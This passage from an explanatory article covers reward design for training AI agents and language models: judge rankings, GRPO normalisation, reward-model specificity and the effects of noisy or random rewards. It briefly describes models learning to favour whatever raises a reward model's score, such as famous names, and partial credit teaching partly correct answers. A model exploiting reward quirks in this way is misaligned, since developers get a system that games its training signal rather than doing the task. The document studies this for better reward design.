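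The more consistently the judge ranks two states, the larger the reward for moving between them. The reward is 0.41 when the judge's rankings split 60 to 40 and 2.20 when they split 90 to 10, so an unsure judge has little influence on the agent.

To test how much inconsistency this method can handle, Lin and colleagues added random errors to correct rankings. When the rankings were right 60% of the time, agents earned almost nothing with one ranking per pair but came close to the best possible return with ten. These errors were independent, which makes repetition more effective. If a judge instead makes the same mistake all ten times, its ranking looks certain and the agent gets a large reward for the wrong move.

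Real judges fell between these cases. Asking Mixtral, an open model, about each pair five times sped up learning, so at least some of its errors varied between queries. With one query per pair, Mixtral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranked only 54% to 65% of pairs correctly in the two worlds with locked doors, and no agent learned from their rankings there. With these two judges, using the score directly worked better for training a simulated one-legged robot to hop. The researchers suspect this was because their prompt asked the judges to compare speeds, which encouraged the robot to go ever faster instead of simply moving forward.

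Müller and Kudenko tested their potential-based method with small vision-language models as judges. The judges were right about 48% to 75% of image pairs, depending on the task. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. One judge, Ovis2, chose the second image at least 80% of the time on every task it judged.

Even so, agents learned faster with the change in potential added than with the task reward alone on all five tasks where the judge did better than chance. Adding the fitted score directly, without taking differences, worked about as well on two of those tasks but led to worse policies on the other three. On the two tasks where the judge's labels were no better than chance, adding the change in potential still helped slightly.

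In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Accuracy of 60% or more clearly sped up learning. Labels that were always wrong slowed agents down at first but eventually gave better results than no labels. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may make an agent explore more. Some of the slight improvement seen with the judge's potential may therefore have come from extra exploration rather than the judge's knowledge.

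### Training language models on relative scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, adjusts reward size automatically. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. The software then subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation:

push = (score − group average) / (group's standard deviation)

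Training makes answers with a positive push more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The table shows the result for four groups of scores.

| Scores | Push on each answer |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.701 and 0.700 | +1 and −1 |
| 1, 0.9 and 0 | +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41 |
| 1, 0.1 and 0 | +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82 |

Subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. This leaves only the order when there are two answers, but with three or more, the relative gaps between rewards still matter. For example, the last two groups have the same order, but training makes the middle answer more likely in one and less likely in the other.

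GRPO also removes differences in importance between prompts. Even if a judge gave a reward of 100 for correcting dangerous medical advice and 0.2 for correcting a spelling mistake, GRPO with groups of two responses would reinforce both corrections equally. More accurate reward sizes from the judge would not change this.

Small errors become a problem when every answer in a group is about equally good. If the scores differ only because of noise, the division makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality would be. This is likely to happen more often as training succeeds, because more groups contain only good answers.

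### Different rewards for equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that most reward models are prone to this problem because they almost never give two answers the same score. One of their prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Several names are correct, since the tournament includes singles and doubles, and all are equally good answers. Skywork, a widely used reward model, scored them very differently.

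| Answer | Correct? | Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

If a GRPO group contained the answers Djokovic, Hsieh, Cabal and Farah, the pushes would be +1.41, +0.41, −0.63 and −1.20. All four answers are right, but training would teach the model to name Djokovic and avoid Farah. Over many such prompts, a model could learn to prefer famous names, or anything else that raises the score.

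The researchers propose measuring two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs with one better answer in which that answer scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the share of pairs with equally good answers in which the scores differ by no more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork reached 83.3% for discriminative ability in this example but only 25% for specificity. Standard tests mostly measure discriminative ability. RewardBench 2 has a section on equally good answers, but it contributes only a sixteenth of the average score.

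A tie is a fault when the answers differ in quality, as with many of GPT-5's ties, but correct when they are equally good. Raising the tolerance produces more ties of both kinds. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a reward model whose errors are spread evenly over a range of up to half the gap between neighbouring quality levels. If ε is the tolerance as a fraction of that gap, then for neighbouring levels

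discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At ε = 0, the model ranks every unequal pair correctly and gives no two answers the same score. The average of the two measures is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 78% and 89%. If there are only two quality levels, splitting the scores at a threshold halfway between them makes both measures 100%.

The proof of this perfect result assumes that errors never exceed half the gap and that someone knows where to put the threshold. The Wimbledon scores don't meet the first condition. Farah's correct answer scores below Sock's wrong one, so no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones.

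The researchers estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model several times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much the score varies. They then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart and give every answer in a group the same reward. On the RewardBench 2 section about equally good answers, this made the models tested less likely to separate those answers, but somewhat worse at separating answers that differ in quality.

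The effect on trained models was larger. In one experiment, the reward combined how well an answer followed instructions with an irrelevant style preference. The model trained on the raw reward overdid the style and followed instructions less well, while the one trained on grouped rewards kept its ability to follow instructions. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with popular reward models and tested them on following instructions and on mathematics. Grouped rewards never did significantly worse than raw ones and often did much better.

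Grouping rewards deliberately discards information about their size, as ONI's labels and Atari reward clipping do. This helps when small differences in reward are mostly error. But if a reward model can reliably distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, grouping them removes a difference that the model in training could have learned.

### Accurate rewards can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues proposed that a reward model needs high variance as well as accuracy, because the model in training otherwise gets too weak a signal. The formula for two answers shows why. The variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)², so

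slope = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × standard deviation of the reward

and training without normalisation slows down in proportion to the standard deviation. The variance depends on the model in training as well as on the reward model. If a chatbot gives answer A 99.9% of the time, the standard deviation is small even when the two rewards are far apart.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes up for a small standard deviation but scales useful variance and noise alike. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore argue that reward differences between good and bad answers help training, while differences between equally good answers harm it.

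If all answers in a group have the same reward, there is no difference to enlarge. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, had this problem when they trained models on logic puzzles with a variant of GRPO. Early in training, the models often solved none of the puzzles in a batch, so every answer earned the same reward and the models learned nothing from the batch. When too few groups had differing rewards, the researchers repeated those groups to fill the batch.

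### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that even correct rewards can hold training back. They analyse a simple model with one prompt and a fixed set of answers. In the simplest version, each answer has a number that determines its probability, and training changes this number at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

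Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average, but the probability of a common answer changes much faster than that of a rare one. In the invented example below, the average reward at the start of training is 0.19 with the true rewards and 0.01 if the mediocre answer wrongly gets 0.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate if mediocre gets 0 |
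|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.6 | +0.123 | −0.003 |
| Poor | 69% | 0 | −0.131 | −0.007 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's probability rises about 15 times as fast as the excellent one's and soon nears 100%. The excellent answer's probability falls to about 0.2% before it recovers. By a rough calculation, the excellent answer takes more than ten times as long to become the most likely answer as it does with the incorrect reward. Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long.

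Some errors in reward size do little harm. If an answer's reward is already below the starting average, the answer usually becomes less likely, so it rarely matters whether its reward is slightly too low or far too low. Errors on answers the model almost never gives also have little effect. But giving a moderately high reward to a poor answer can slow training, even if a better answer still has the highest reward.

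These effects explain why ranking accuracy is a limited guide to how training will go. It counts every wrongly ordered pair equally and doesn't account for how likely the model is to give each answer. Shang and colleagues designed versions of the measure that take this into account. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but their relationship to those results could still be weak.

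The theory leaves out much of real training, including how learning from one prompt affects answers to others. But one of its predictions held up in experiments with language models. Giving partial credit for partly correct answers could make training worse when the model was much more likely to write those than fully correct ones.

In the key-and-door game, by contrast, agents rarely succeeded without rewards for intermediate steps. Those rewards helped because an agent has to pick up the key to reach the goal. A model that gives a partly correct answer has already finished, so rewarding that answer can teach it to give such answers instead of correct ones.

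### How much noise can training tolerate?

Some language models improve even when their rewards are random. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with correct, random and incorrect rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a mathematics test (MATH500), puzzles that define new operations (Operation), and a mixed set of logic puzzles (SynLogic).

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
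|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards gave the best result in every row. Wu and colleagues conclude that models still improve with bad rewards mainly on tasks they can already do, as measured by whether at least one of several attempts is right. By this measure, Qwen was strong at mathematics and Llama was not, while both were strong on Operation. But random rewards also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, even though it was weak there.

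Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could do this for any Operation puzzle, and both improved on those puzzles with random rewards, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with solving problems. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for using the right answer format, its MATH500 score rose to 55.3%, almost as high as with random rewards. So if a model improves after training on a judge's rewards, that is weak evidence that the rewards were right, unless a copy trained on random rewards improves less.
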